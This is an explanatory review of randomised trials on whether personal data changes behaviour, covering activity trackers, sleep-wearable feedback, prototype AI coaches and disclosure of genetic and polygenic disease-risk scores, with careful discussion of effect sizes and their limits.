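The extra walking didn't produce detectable gains in mobility, quality of life or mental health. The evidence is strongest for mental health, where the effect across nine trials was 0.07 (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.23) and the reviewers rated the certainty as high. A large average benefit or harm is therefore unlikely. The intervals for mobility and quality of life are much wider, so moderate gains or losses remain possible. None of the trials measured these outcomes beyond the short term, so they would have missed any benefit that takes a year to appear.

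In nearly all of these trials, the comparison group got little or no help. Three compared a tracker with another active programme, such as exercise prescription, and found differences of 219, 341 and −92 steps a day. All three intervals included zero. A tracker may be about as good as other ways of getting people to walk, but these three trials were too small to establish that.

### A weight-loss programme that did worse with a tracker

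The IDEA trial at the University of Pittsburgh tested a tracker on people who were already getting a lot of help. It enrolled 471 overweight or obese adults aged 18 to 35 (Jakicic, Davis and colleagues, 2016, *Effect of Wearable Technology Combined With a Lifestyle Intervention*). For six months, they all ate a low-calorie diet, attended weekly group sessions, built up to 300 minutes of exercise a week and kept a diary that staff returned with comments.

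After that, the group sessions became monthly, and staff added short phone calls and text messages for everyone. One group now logged its food and exercise on a website, while the other received an armband that measured activity and energy use, along with software for logging food.

The researchers designed the trial to detect an extra 2.3 kg of weight loss in the armband group. Instead, after two years that group had lost 2.4 kg less than the comparison group (3.5 kg versus 5.9 kg). The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 1.0 to 3.7 kg, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

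This doesn't show that trackers make people regain weight. The device can't have caused two differences that existed at six months, before anyone had an armband. About 0.7 kg of the gap was already there, and the group due to receive armbands had increased its sustained exercise by 76 minutes a week less than the other group.

People also used the armband very little. Of the 237 people in that group, 191 wore it for at least a day. Half of those wore it on 170 days or fewer over about a year and a half, typically for four hours on the days they wore it. About a quarter of all participants did not provide a final weight. The two groups did not differ significantly in activity, diet, body fat or fitness, and Jakicic and colleagues did not identify the cause of the weight difference. The trial gives good reason to doubt that an armband adds anything to an intensive programme, but much weaker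 evidence that it does harm.

An earlier trial had a more encouraging result. Shuger, Barry and colleagues (2011), in *Electronic feedback in a diet- and physical activity-based lifestyle intervention*, assigned 197 inactive, overweight adults to a self-help manual, a group programme, an armband, or the armband and group programme together. According to *Impact of remote patient monitoring on clinical outcomes*, a review of such trials, only the combination produced significant weight loss at nine months. Trackers may add more to less effective programmes, which could explain the difference from IDEA. Jakicic and colleagues put the average loss from the earlier group programme at about 2 kg, compared with about 8 kg from their own after a similar time.

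### Why keeping track might work

Everyone in IDEA tracked their behaviour somehow, so the trial can't show whether tracking helps. A more useful source is a 2016 meta-analysis by Harkin and colleagues, which combined 138 randomised studies of interventions that got people to monitor their progress towards a goal. According to Talebirad and colleagues' summary, these interventions helped people reach their goals, and the effects were larger when people recorded their progress or reported it to someone.

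A simple explanation for the basic effect is that trackers correct small mistakes about how active people have been that day. Suppose someone wants to walk 8,000 steps a day. At six in the evening she has walked 5,500, but after a busy day she assumes she is nearly there and plans to stay in. A step count shows her that she needs to walk for about another 25 minutes. She already knew that walking was good for her, but not how far she was from her goal. The tracker can correct her again tomorrow because the count changes every day. A heart risk score can't provide similar daily corrections because it barely changes from one month to the next.

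Recording and reporting may add to this, because a written figure is harder to forget or explain away and a reported one will be seen by someone else. This could help explain IDEA's result, since the website group had to think about each day's exercise to type it in, while the armband recorded some of it automatically. The trial did not test this explanation, and a simpler one is that people spent a lot of time not wearing the armband.

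Reaching a goal is also different from making a good decision. Monitoring should help someone stick to a sensible exercise plan, but it could equally help her stick to a diet she doesn't need.

### What happened when the payments stopped

The TRIPPA trial in Singapore tested whether money makes trackers work better (Finkelstein, Haaland and colleagues, 2016, *Effectiveness of activity trackers with and without incentives to increase physical activity*). It assigned 800 employees of 13 organisations to four groups. The control group got no tracker. The second group got a Fitbit Zip, a small pedometer worn at the waist. The third and fourth groups got the Fitbit and also earned money by walking, for a charity in the third group and for themselves in the fourth.

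People in the two incentive groups earned S$15 for a week with 50,000 to 70,000 steps and S$30, about US$22, for a week with more. The other two groups received S$4 a week however much they walked. The payments lasted six months, and the researchers measured everyone again six months later.

The main outcome was minutes per week of moderate-to-vigorous activity in spells of at least ten minutes. The table gives the difference between each group and the control group, with 95% confidence intervals.

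| Group | At 6 months, when payments ended | At 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Fitbit only | +16 (−2 to 35) | +37 (19 to 56) |
| Fitbit and charity donations | +21 (2 to 39) | +32 (12 to 51) |
| Fitbit and cash | +29 (10 to 47) | +15 (−5 to 34) |

The cash group was the most active while the payments lasted, although its lead over the Fitbit-only group could have been due to chance. Six months after the payments ended, it was doing 23 fewer minutes of activity a week than the Fitbit-only group, a statistically significant difference. The cash may have replaced people's own reasons for exercising, leaving them less motivated when it ended than if nobody had paid them. The charity group showed no such drop. People who walked for a cause may have kept their own reasons, but the researchers did not ask them.

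The tracker groups did better at 12 months partly because their activity fell less over the year than the control group's. This may help explain why the Fitbit-only result at 12 months was surprisingly good, even though the effect of a new gadget should fade. The intervals at 6 and 12 months also overlap, so the apparent growth in the effect may be chance.

None of the groups improved in weight, blood pressure, fitness or quality of life at either point. Finkelstein and colleagues had designed the trial to detect a gain of 30 minutes a week because they thought a smaller gain was unlikely to improve health. The Fitbit-only group exceeded that gain at 12 months but showed no health benefit.

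TRIPPA's measurements are more trustworthy than those of many earlier trials. Finkelstein and colleagues point out that in most older pedometer studies, the device meant to motivate people also counted their steps. Someone who wore it for more hours would appear to walk more. In TRIPPA, all four groups wore a separate sealed monitor, which showed no readings, for a week at each assessment.

### Measuring something people enjoy

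Jordan Etkin, a professor at Duke University, argues that measuring an enjoyable activity can make it feel more like work, as paying people to do it can. *Why Counting Your Steps Could Make You Unhappier*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, describes six experiments in which people coloured, read or walked. Those whose output Etkin measured did more of the activity but enjoyed it less, and they did less of it once the measuring stopped. The abstract of Etkin's 2016 paper, reprinted in officeinsight's *Research Design Connection*, attributes the effect to measurement drawing attention to output.

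Step counts alone are not enough to judge whether a tracker helps. Suppose a woman walks for 30 minutes each evening because she enjoys it. With a tracker she walks for 40 minutes, but she hurries and keeps checking her wrist. A trial that measured only steps would record a gain, though she might reasonably prefer her old walks. If she then lost the tracker and walked for only 20 minutes, she would be walking less than before she had it.

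In *Living by the numbers*, Pettinico and Milne (2017) found that quantification increased motivation in several areas of life, although older people were harder to convince of its benefits. A person can be more motivated to reach a number while enjoying the activity less, so this finding is compatible with Etkin's.

The tracker trials offer only indirect evidence on whether measuring an activity makes people enjoy it less or do less of it later. If measurement regularly spoiled a large part of people's day, average mental health should have suffered in the trials that Hamdani and colleagues reviewed, and it did not. But those trials used questionnaires about symptoms such as depression and anxiety, which could easily miss a small loss of enjoyment on an evening walk. In TRIPPA, the Fitbit-only group was still more active than the control group six months after the programme ended. This seems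 to conflict with Etkin's finding that people do less once they stop measuring, but some of the group may still have been wearing their Fitbits.

Etkin's result probably matters less for people who never enjoyed exercise. A man who walks only because his doctor told him to has little pleasure to lose, and seeing his step count may give him some satisfaction. Trackers may therefore suit reluctant exercisers better than keen ones. A trial could test this by measuring how much people enjoy the activity before they get the device.

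### Sleep data with someone to explain it

Sleep differs from walking because people can't simply decide to do more of it, and trying harder can make it worse. People with insomnia tend to report less sleep than sensors record. The Novel Insomnia Treatment Experiment (NITE), reported in *Does providing feedback and guidance on sleep perceptions using sleep wearables* (Spina, Andrillon and colleagues, 2023), tested whether showing people that gap and explaining it would relieve their insomnia.

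One randomised trial recruited 113 adults in Australia, nearly all of whom met the diagnostic criteria for insomnia. At the start, they reported sleeping 39 minutes a night less than a Fitbit recorded. Both groups wore a Fitbit for five weeks, and most participants also wore a headband that records brain waves.

People in the intervention group could see their Fitbit data. They had a one-hour session with a provisional psychologist, who used their own records to explain why people's perception of their sleep can differ from sensor readings. They also received a weekly report that compared their sleep diary with the sensor data and explained how to interpret the differences. The control group could not see its sensor data and had a half-hour session on how sleep works and good sleep habits. Both groups had two short check-in calls.

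Both groups started at about 17 on a standard questionnaire of insomnia severity, which counts as moderate insomnia. After the programme, the intervention group scored 11.2 and the control group scored 13.3, a medium effect size of 0.51. The intervention group also reported less disturbed sleep, with an effect size of 0.42. In the intervention group, 59% still met the criteria for insomnia disorder, compared with 78% of the control group, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

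The intervention group felt better about their sleep, but the groups did not differ meaningfully in daytime impairment, fatigue, depression, anxiety or sleep duration. Both slept about 6 hours 50 minutes a night, according to Fitbit estimates. Many participants said that the information had eased their worry but had not changed how they slept. For comparison, Spina and colleagues give an average effect of 0.85 for cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia, the established psychological treatment.

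It isn't clear why the programme worked. If it had helped by correcting people's beliefs about their sleep, the gap between diary and Fitbit estimates should have shrunk more in the intervention group, but it shrank by about the same amount in both groups, to roughly 15 minutes. Some of the original gap may have been device error, because Fitbits tend to overestimate sleep in people with insomnia. Experiments with sham sleep scores test more directly whether a reassuring reading alone can make people feel better.

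The intervention group also spent twice as long in its main session, and extra attention can help people with insomnia. Higher expectations are a less likely explanation, because the control group had expected slightly more from its programme. The trial had no third group that saw its sleep data without any explanation, so it can't show whether the data helped, the guidance helped, or people needed both.

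That missing group matters because it would have been closest to ordinary users, who get a score each morning without a psychologist's help. Some ordinary users become anxious about their sleep data, and Spina and colleagues suggest that data without help in managing worries might have kept some of their own participants anxious too. Participants in NITE learned to compare a device's reading with their own experience instead of just accepting it, and the trial's result is modest evidence for doing so.

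### How much of the effect comes from the data

NITE combined data with a psychologist, and most activity trials also combine data with other support. Every meta-analysis in the umbrella review included programmes with several parts, such as coaching, goals, diaries or phone calls. In one trial that Tang and colleagues describe, women in the intervention group got a Fitbit along with 26 weeks of group classes, social support and an individual exercise plan, while the control group received only health information. If the first group walked more, the Fitbit may have contributed little.

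Some researchers have separated the effect of feedback from the effect of being monitored by giving everyone the same device. In another trial in Tang and colleagues' review, 466 people wore a heart rate and movement monitor for eight weeks, and some of them saw their results only at the end. Any difference between the groups must come from the feedback, because both groups wore the monitor and knew they were being measured.

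Researchers can also test reminders separately. *Impact of remote patient monitoring on clinical outcomes* describes a trial in which 67 overweight or obese adults wore a Fitbit, and some also received text messages three times a day telling them to be active. Both groups became slightly more active, and the messages produced a small additional gain that lasted one week.

Two other designs come closer to isolating the value of the data itself. *The Effectiveness of a Web-Based Computer-Tailored Physical Activity Intervention* compared computer-generated personal advice based on Fitbit data with advice based on people's own reports. If both groups did equally well, the advice would matter more than the measurement. In *Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Stabilizing Sleep Hours of Japanese Workers*, a phone app had a 50% chance each time of sending workers feedback on their sleep, so researchers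 could compare the same person's sleep with and without feedback. This removes differences between people, although Monday's feedback may still affect Wednesday's sleep.

Novelty is harder to remove, because every tracker is new when a trial begins. Finkelstein and colleagues argue that people learn most of what a simple tracker can teach them early on, since after a few weeks someone with a regular routine knows roughly how many steps she takes. They cite market research in which more than half of US buyers had stopped wearing their trackers, a third of them within six months. In one trial that Brickwood and colleagues reviewed, every participant had stopped wearing the tracker by the end. The 12-month results from older adults suggest that some gains last, but these results come from only a handful of trials.

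People may also change their behaviour because they know they are being watched. Longhini and colleagues point out that this could make control groups more active too, which would lead the trials to underestimate the effect of trackers. The opposite bias is also likely, because people who volunteer to wear a device in a trial are probably keener than the average tracker owner.

Nearly all of these trials report average changes, which can't show whether a tracker acts as a nudge or corrects beliefs. The average would be the same whether a programme got everyone to walk 1,300 more steps, including those who already walked plenty, or got only the less active half to walk 2,600 more.

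### AI coaches that read the data

NITE's guidance took a trained person an hour per participant. An AI coach could offer similar guidance to every tracker owner at little cost, and Longhini and colleagues thought that chatbots showed great promise for promoting exercise. Much of the research on AI coaches that interpret wearable data still consists of prototypes and small field studies.

Zhu, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Designing KRIYA*, built a prototype that discusses a user's steps and sleep. In the morning it forecasts the day from information such as sleep, schedule and weather, and the user picks a realistic range of steps, called a Comfort Zone, instead of a single target. In the evening it compares the user's step count with that range and suggests possible reasons for any difference. It is meant to get people to ask why a day went as it did, whereas a dashboard might make them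 feel they had failed.

The researchers interviewed 18 college students who tried KRIYA. The students rated it easy to use, and some said they felt curious about results that would otherwise have felt like personal failures. But they were all looking at made-up data rather than their own, and the study did not measure whether they later slept or walked differently. It shows that the students liked the idea, which is a reasonable first step in designing a product.

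In a field study described by Talebirad and colleagues, people used a context-aware chatbot for several weeks. Those who told it more about their circumstances got more specific and relevant suggestions, while inaccurate suggestions discouraged some people from using it. People chose how much to share, and those who shared most may have been the keenest to begin with, so the study can't show that sharing more caused a better experience.

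KRIYA's What-If Planning feature addresses a problem with forecasts that change behaviour. It shows a user the probability that she will stay within her Comfort Zone and how that probability would change if she took a short walk after class, just as a student could be given one forecast for working and another for stopping. But the coach needs an estimate of the walk's effect, which is hard to get from a record of her past days. If she has usually walked after class on days when she already felt energetic, the data will make the walk look more effective than it is.

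Wearables make such claims unusually easy to test. The coach could suggest the walk on randomly chosen days, much as the Japanese researchers did with their sleep feedback, and compare the results with those on other days. After a few months, the user would have an estimate based on her own responses instead of other people's.

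## Randomised trials of personalised disease predictions

A genetic risk estimate, unlike a step count, barely changes over a lifetime, and most people see theirs only once. In randomised trials since the 1990s, people who received such estimates rarely changed their habits, though some started a medicine and a few changed their insurance.

### How a polygenic risk score works

To build a polygenic risk score for heart disease, researchers compare the DNA of people with and without the disease and estimate how much each common gene variant raises or lowers the odds of having it. Nearly all of these effects are tiny. A person's score is the sum of these estimates, each multiplied by the number of copies of that variant the person carries (zero, one or two).

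Suppose a score used only two variants, A with a weight of 0.10 and B with a weight of 0.05. A woman with two copies of A and one of B would score 0.25. If the average person scored 0.15, she would be 0.10 above average. The weights are logarithms of odds ratios, so her odds of the disease would be about 10% higher than average.

Real scores use many more variants. Knowles, Zarafshar and colleagues (2017) used 19 variants in *Impact of a Genetic Risk Score for Coronary Artery Disease*, while some recent scores use millions. Hammoura, Åkerlund and colleagues (2026), in *High Polygenic Risk of CAD Is Similar to That of Diabetes*, studied a score based on data from more than 269,000 people with coronary artery disease and 1,178,000 without it. The 20% of people with the highest scores had about the same risk of the disease as people with diabetes.

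Researchers turn a genetic score into a probability by combining it with an ordinary risk estimate. Knowles and colleagues multiplied the ordinary estimate by a factor based on the score. In their reference data, each standard deviation of genetic score raised heart risk by 18%. Someone with an ordinary ten-year risk of 10% would therefore have a combined risk of 11.8% if their score were one standard deviation above average, or 8.5% if it were one standard deviation below.

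This matters most for people close to a decision threshold. If a doctor recommends a statin above 10% risk, a score one standard deviation above average moves a patient from 9% to 10.6%, above the threshold. A patient at 5% would need a score more than four standard deviations above average, which almost nobody has. Newer scores change risk estimates more, but they still change few decisions for people far from the threshold.

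### How much accuracy the score adds

Researchers often measure a model's accuracy with the C-statistic, the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a person who later develops heart disease than to one who does not. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Banjer (2026), in *Polygenic Risk Scores in Cardiovascular Prevention*, describes a study of White British volunteers in which adding a polygenic score to a standard calculator raised the C-statistic from 0.718 to 0.753, so the calculator would rank about 35 more of every 1,000 such pairs correctly. *From Risk Markers to Preventive Action*, another review, reports a smaller gain in one large cohort, from 0.76 to 0.78, and no significant gain among middle-aged white participants in two American cohorts.

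The score seems to add more for younger adults, whose calculated risk is often low because they are young. Banjer cites a study of health checks in Britain's National Health Service. Among people aged 40 to 54 who later had a major cardiovascular event, the ordinary calculator had rated 26.0% as high-risk, and adding a polygenic score raised this to 38.4%.

A polygenic score used alone misses most future cases. In an analysis of published scores for coronary artery disease, a cut-off that wrongly flagged 5% of the people who stayed healthy caught a median of 12% of those who fell ill. Among 1,000 people, 50 of whom will develop the disease, such a score would flag 6 of the 50 and about 48 people who will stay healthy. Scores also tend to be less accurate for people whose ancestry differs from that of the original research volunteers, most of whom were European.

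Despite these limits, the scores have reached clinics. The American College of Cardiology's *Integrated Polygenic Risk Scores Offer Implementable Framework For Predicting CV Traits* (2026) describes a test that covers eight cardiovascular traits and is now available to order.

### Genetic results and everyday habits

Before these trials, researchers disagreed about how people would respond to genetic risk estimates. Some expected a result from a person's own DNA to be unusually motivating. Others feared that people would see a genetic risk as unavoidable and give up. Others still expected little effect either way, because other kinds of risk information had changed behaviour only slightly.

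*The impact of communicating genetic risks of disease on risk-reducing health behaviour* (Hollands, French and colleagues, 2016) combined 18 trials in which adults received a disease risk estimate based on their DNA. The comparison groups received either no estimate or one based on other information, such as family history. The table shows the pooled results for the behaviours with the most data. An odds ratio below 1 means that people who received a DNA-based estimate were less likely to quit smoking than the comparison group, and a positive d means that they did better.

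| Behaviour | Trials | People | Effect (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quitting smoking | 6 | 2,663 | odds ratio 0.92 (0.63 to 1.35) |
| Healthier diet | 7 | 1,784 | d = 0.12 (0.00 to 0.24) |
| Physical activity | 6 | 1,704 | d = −0.03 (−0.13 to 0.08) |
| Attending screening or a support programme | 2 | 891 | d = −0.04 (−0.20 to 0.11) |

None of these effects is statistically significant, though the effect on diet is close. If it is real, about 55 in 100 people who got a DNA result would eat better than the average person in the comparison group. The smoking result is less certain. If 10 in 100 smokers would quit without a DNA result, the confidence interval allows for anywhere from about 6 to 13 quitting with one.

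Five of the trials measured motivation or intention to change, and it did not rise. The trials showed no sign of increased depression or anxiety, but only two measured depression and only three measured anxiety.

Hollands and colleagues rated the evidence as low quality for every behaviour except attendance, where it was moderate. They judged only four of the 18 trials to have a low risk of bias. Nearly all the trials of smoking, diet and exercise relied on people's own reports. In ten trials, the groups differed in more than the DNA result. In one of these, smokers who got a result also received four counselling calls, so the calls may explain their higher quit rate.

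Biases like these usually make a programme look better than it is, so they probably aren't hiding a large benefit. A better reason for caution is that the trials were a weak test of personalised predictions. Five of the six smoking trials told people about a single gene, which is a much cruder prediction than a modern polygenic score. Smokers also already knew that smoking was dangerous, so they had few mistaken beliefs for a test result to correct.

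To see whether people responded to their own results, Hollands and colleagues compared those who learned that they had a risky variant with those who learned that they did not. In the smoking trials, the odds of quitting were 1.26 times as high among those who learned that they had one, but the interval ran from 0.81 to 1.97, so there was no clear difference. This also counts against the worry that bad news makes people fatalistic and less likely to quit.

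*The effect of communicating the genetic risk of cardiometabolic disorders*, a separate review, added newer trials, including one with 1,607 people, and found no evidence that telling people their genetic risk improved their diet or exercise. In *Changes in anxiety and depression levels and meat intake*, a later trial of healthy young adults, participants who believed their genetic risk was high did not improve their diet.

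### Adding genes to an ordinary risk estimate

Halmesvaara, Lonna and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of supplementing traditional risk information with polygenic risk score*, tested scores built from millions of genetic variants. They randomised 3,177 Finnish adults who had taken part in a national health survey. All participants could see their ten-year risk of type 2 diabetes and coronary heart disease on a web portal. The control group's estimate used ordinary factors such as weight, cholesterol, blood pressure, smoking and family history. The other group's estimate added a polygenic score, which the portal also displayed separately. Both groups received a written report with lifestyle advice and a calculator that showed how changes such as quitting smoking would alter their risk.

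An average of 78 days later, the groups reported almost the same habits. The genetic group reported slightly more physical activity, equivalent to ten minutes of moderate exercise a week, but the interval ran from 30 minutes less to 50 minutes more. The genetic group drank 1.46 servings of alcohol a week and the control group 1.34. Both scored 3.51 on a five-point scale of how often they ate fruit and vegetables. At 81 days, 9.0% of the genetic group and 8.5% of the control group had sought a medical examination or treatment because of their results. None of these differences was statistically significant.

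The main weakness is dropout. About 62% of participants did not return the survey about habits, and 87% did not return the one about medical care. Dropout was similar in both groups, so the comparison is probably fair, but the people who stayed were better educated than those who left. The researchers also had no usable record of most people's habits before the trial.

Most people also received good news, which gave them little new reason to change. Among those who returned the survey about habits, 73% had a low risk of diabetes and 79% a low risk of heart disease. The effect was no larger among people at higher risk, though that comparison was less precise. Halmesvaara and colleagues did not separately analyse people whose genetic risk was high but ordinary risk low, or the reverse, who stood to learn the most from the score.

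Because everyone in the trial received some estimate, it cannot show whether ordinary risk estimates work. Other trials have tested them, also with weak results. Canfell, Woods and colleagues (2025), in *Consumer Health Informatics to Advance Precision Prevention*, report that ordinary heart-risk assessment has no effect on heart attacks and strokes, but may slightly lower blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking in people at high risk. Banjer describes another trial, INFORM, in which people received web-based lifestyle advice and a heart-risk estimate with or without genetic information. Neither version meaningfully changed their measured physical activity or emotional wellbeing.

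The Finnish results did little to motivate people, but they didn't seem to upset them either. In *Psychosocial Effects of Receiving Genome-Wide Polygenic Risk Information*, Halmesvaara, Vornanen and colleagues (2022) found no significant distress in the same project.

### A result that led to a prescription

The MI-GENES trial at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had a different outcome. It tested a score based on 28 genetic variants linked to heart disease but not to blood pressure or cholesterol (Kullo, Jouni and colleagues, 2015, *Design of a randomized controlled trial of disclosing genomic risk*). The score therefore added information to ordinary risk calculators, which already count blood pressure and cholesterol.

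The 203 people who completed the trial were white, had a ten-year heart risk of between 5% and 20%, and were not taking statins. About half were given a risk estimate without the genetic score, and the rest were given one that included it. A genetic counsellor explained the result in person. Each patient and a doctor then used an electronic decision aid to decide together whether to start a statin.

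Six months later, 39% of the genetic group had started a statin, compared with 22% of the control group. LDL cholesterol, the kind that statins lower, averaged 96.5 mg/dL in the genetic group and 105.9 in the control group.

Whether these were good decisions depends partly on how much the drug would help the people who started it. Some evidence suggests that it helps people with high genetic scores more. In an analysis of 48,421 people, which Banjer cites, statins cut the rate of heart disease by 13% in people at low genetic risk and by 48% in those at high genetic risk.

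The same reasoning should lead some people to decide against the drug. In preliminary results from patients at moderate risk, adding a polygenic score moved 11.6% into a higher risk category and 14.9% into a lower one (EMJ's *PRS Refines CAD Prevention*). Doctors who consistently follow such scores would sometimes advise against a statin they would otherwise have recommended.

### Nine events against two

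*Effect of disclosing a polygenic risk score for coronary heart disease* (Naderian, Hamed and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the medical records of everyone who had completed MI-GENES. Over a median of 9.5 years, 9 of the 100 people in the control group had a major cardiovascular event, compared with 2 of the 103 in the genetic group. The control group had four strokes, four heart attacks and one cardiovascular death. The genetic group had one heart attack and one procedure to open a blocked artery.

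Events occurred at about a fifth of the control group's rate (hazard ratio 0.20, 95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.94), so the true reduction could be anywhere from 6% to 96%. The genetic group was also less likely to have a stress test or heart scan (29% compared with 47%), which may mean that fewer people had symptoms.

Nobody was lost to follow-up, and the doctors who classified the events did not know which group each person had been in. But there were only 11 events, and one more heart attack in the genetic group would have made the difference statistically non-significant.

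The reduction is also much larger than the extra statins can easily explain. If 17 more people in every 100 had taken a statin for the whole period, each had a 9% risk without it, and the drug cut that risk by 48%, it would have prevented 17 × 0.09 × 0.48 = 0.7 events per 100 people, a reduction of about 8%. The trial recorded 7 fewer events per 100. In practice, the gap in statin use lasted only about four years, and the gap in LDL cholesterol about three. Earlier treatment may have some lasting benefit, but most of the difference in events is probably due to chance.

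The follow-up was also unplanned. Kullo and colleagues designed MI-GENES to measure cholesterol, and the decision to compare heart attacks and strokes came later. Researchers who look at new outcomes after a trial has ended have more chances to find a striking difference, and unremarkable results are less likely to be published. Naderian and colleagues acknowledge that chance could explain their result and call for larger trials. The six-month results on statins and cholesterol are much more reliable, because cholesterol was the trial's planned outcome.

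After six months, the researchers sent the control group their own genetic scores by post. The difference in statin use still lasted for years, which suggests that a letter had less effect than a meeting with a counsellor and a doctor. The evidence for this is weak because the trial did not randomise the method of delivery.

### Less sunburn, but no less sun

A large Australian trial used an instrument to measure one of the habits that skin cancer prevention depends on. In *Impact of personal genomic risk information on melanoma prevention behaviors*, Smit, Allen and colleagues (2021) randomised 1,025 adults of European ancestry who had never had melanoma. The intervention group sent in saliva samples and received a booklet with their personal risk, based on 40 genetic variants, followed by a call from a genetic counsellor. Both groups received a general booklet on sun safety.

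Participants wore a small ultraviolet meter on the wrist for ten days at the start and again a year later, and 948 provided the later readings. The two groups had almost the same exposure. Exposure in the intervention group was 1% higher among people with few ordinary risk factors, such as moles or a family history of melanoma, and 1% lower among those with more. Both differences could easily be due to chance.

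However, the intervention group's reported risk of sunburn in the previous month was 28% lower than the control group's, with an interval from 4% to 46%. This is consistent with the meter readings because participants wore the meter uncovered on the wrist, so sunscreen and long sleeves could reduce burns without changing the recorded dose. In the first follow-up, about a month after the booklets arrived, people with more ordinary risk factors reported using more sunscreen and wearing hats more often than similar people in the control group. These differences had faded by twelve months.

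The sunburn result is still weaker evidence than the meter readings. Participants reported sunburn themselves and knew which group they were in. It was also one of many secondary outcomes, and testing many outcomes makes it more likely that one will look significant by chance. People also did not clearly respond to their own results. Those who learned that their genetic risk was high reported more sun protection after a month than those with low risk, but not after a year, and they did not burn less.

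Beliefs about genetics may have influenced the response. The intervention reduced measured exposure by about 8% among people who thought genes play only a small part in who gets melanoma, but increased it by about 6% among those who thought genes largely determine who does. The increase is the fatalism that some researchers had feared, and an overall average would not show it. This result comes from one of several subgroup comparisons, so another trial would need to confirm it.

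The trial found no psychological harm. Worry about melanoma fell slightly in the intervention group, with a drop among people who got a low-risk result and little change among those who got a high-risk one. People told that their risk was low did not become more careless in the sun.

### Learning one's Alzheimer's risk

The REVEAL trials in the United States gave people a prediction they could do little about. The e4 variant of the APOE gene raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. In one trial, 162 relatives of people with the disease attended an education session and received an estimate of their lifetime risk. Some also learned whether they carried e4, while the others' estimates were based only on family history and sex.

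The main fear was that the news would devastate carriers. Robert Green and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2009 that people who learned their gene status were, on average, no more anxious, depressed or distressed about the test over a year than people who did not. Carriers were more distressed about the test than non-carriers. The participants were volunteers who had prepared for the news, so people who learn it unexpectedly from a home DNA kit might react differently.

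A year later, the two groups did not differ clearly in whether they had started taking medicines or vitamins to lower their risk. According to Hollands and colleagues, the odds were 1.26 times as high in the group that learned its gene status, with an interval from 0.58 to 2.72. Within that group, however, carriers had 2.6 times the odds of non-carriers. This fits with bad news prompting people to act and good news reassuring them, which would leave the average almost unchanged. But it was the only significant result among six such comparisons in the review, so it may be due to chance. Even if the difference is real, it would have helped carriers only if the pills lowered their risk.

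Insurance is a clearer case of acting on a prediction. Cathleen Zick and colleagues reported in 2005 that REVEAL participants who learned that they carried e4 were more than five times as likely to change their long-term care insurance as people who had not learned their status. This insurance pays for help at home or in a nursing home, so it is worth more to someone with a higher chance of dementia, even if they can't use the prediction to avoid the disease.

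### When the result changes what a doctor offers

These results may be mixed because predictions work when a clinician offers one easy action, and fail when people have to make lasting changes in their habits. MI-GENES fits this explanation well, since a statin takes one conversation to start and one tablet a day to continue. Most of the trials of smoking, diet and exercise fit it too. Hollands and colleagues note that in earlier, non-randomised studies of families with inherited cancers, people often had screening or preventive surgery after a genetic result.

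A small trial at Stanford suggests that having a pill available is not enough for a genetic risk score to help. Knowles and colleagues randomised 94 people at moderate or higher risk of heart disease to receive or not receive their score from their doctor. To keep the score out of the treatment decision, doctors made their recommendations at the first visit and opened the envelope with the score only at the second, three months later. If the score motivated patients to follow the advice they already had, their cholesterol should have fallen further.

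LDL cholesterol fell by 13 mg/dL in the group that received scores and by 9 in the other, a difference that was not significant. At six months, 23% of the first group and 20% of the other were taking statins. Only 65 people completed the trial, about a third as many as in MI-GENES, so it could have missed a moderate effect. Still, the gap in statin use was only 3 percentage points, compared with 17 in MI-GENES. A likely reason is that in MI-GENES the score could change the recommendation itself. Knowles and colleagues point out that MI-GENES cannot show whether the score mainly influenced the patients or their doctors.

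One of the better trials in the review by Hollands and colleagues supports the same reading. It enrolled people who had not followed advice to be screened for bowel cancer. Getting a genetic result did not make them more likely to go, even though screening is a single action rather than a habit. Doctors were already recommending screening to everyone in the trial, so the result didn't change what they were offered.

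Prostate cancer screening provides a contrast. The British BARCODE1 study calculated polygenic scores for men aged 55 to 69 and offered a blood test, an MRI scan and a biopsy only to the 10% with the highest scores. For *The psychosocial impact of receiving a polygenic risk score*, Hogben, Hainsworth and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 participants, 14 of them in the high-risk group. The men did not feel that their scores had changed their health habits, but those at high risk described getting on with the tests. This is weak evidence, because the men had volunteered for a screening study and there was no control group. But since a biopsy is not easy, it suggests that being offered an action matters more than how easy the action is.

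Genetic predictions therefore seem to change health care mainly when they change what a professional offers. Two results don't fit this explanation neatly. The Australian participants reported fewer sunburns although everyone received the same general advice, and Alzheimer's gene carriers changed their insurance without a doctor suggesting it. The insurance result suggests that people can also act on their own when a prediction makes a particular choice more valuable.

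None of these trials tested the explanation directly. That would take a trial with four groups, in which researchers randomise both whether people learn their genetic score and whether a doctor uses it to make a specific offer. If the explanation is right, learning the score should have a much larger effect when a doctor also makes the offer.

If the benefit comes from the doctor's offer, it may not depend on self-knowledge, because the patient may not need to understand or even see the prediction. A clinic could get much of the same effect by using the scores to decide whom to invite for a discussion about statins. But the patient would still need to know her risk to decide whether the drug was worth taking.

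### Trials under way

The largest trial that has not yet reported its effects on behaviour is in Iwate, the prefecture that had Japan's highest stroke death rates in 2020. Yoshida, Tokutomi and colleagues recruited 2,088 workers at routine health checks, about 80% of them from the police (*Study Profile of the Iwate PGS Assessment and Risk Communication (PARC) Study*, 2026). In 2024, half received a five-page booklet by post showing their genetic risk of ischemic stroke, the kind caused by a blocked blood vessel. The researchers are comparing the two groups' blood pressure, weight, cholesterol, smoking, drinking, mood and anxiety.

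The Iwate team plans to follow participants until 2030, but the control group was due to receive its own booklets after a survey in 2025, so the randomised comparison of people with and without booklets lasts only about a year. The trial is large enough to detect an average difference of 2.5 mm Hg in systolic blood pressure. But only 57 people, or 2.7%, have a genetic risk more than twice the reference level. If they alone responded to the booklet, and each lowered their blood pressure by 10 mm Hg, the average would fall by less than 0.3 mm Hg. The trial could therefore fail to detect an effect even if these people had acted on their results.

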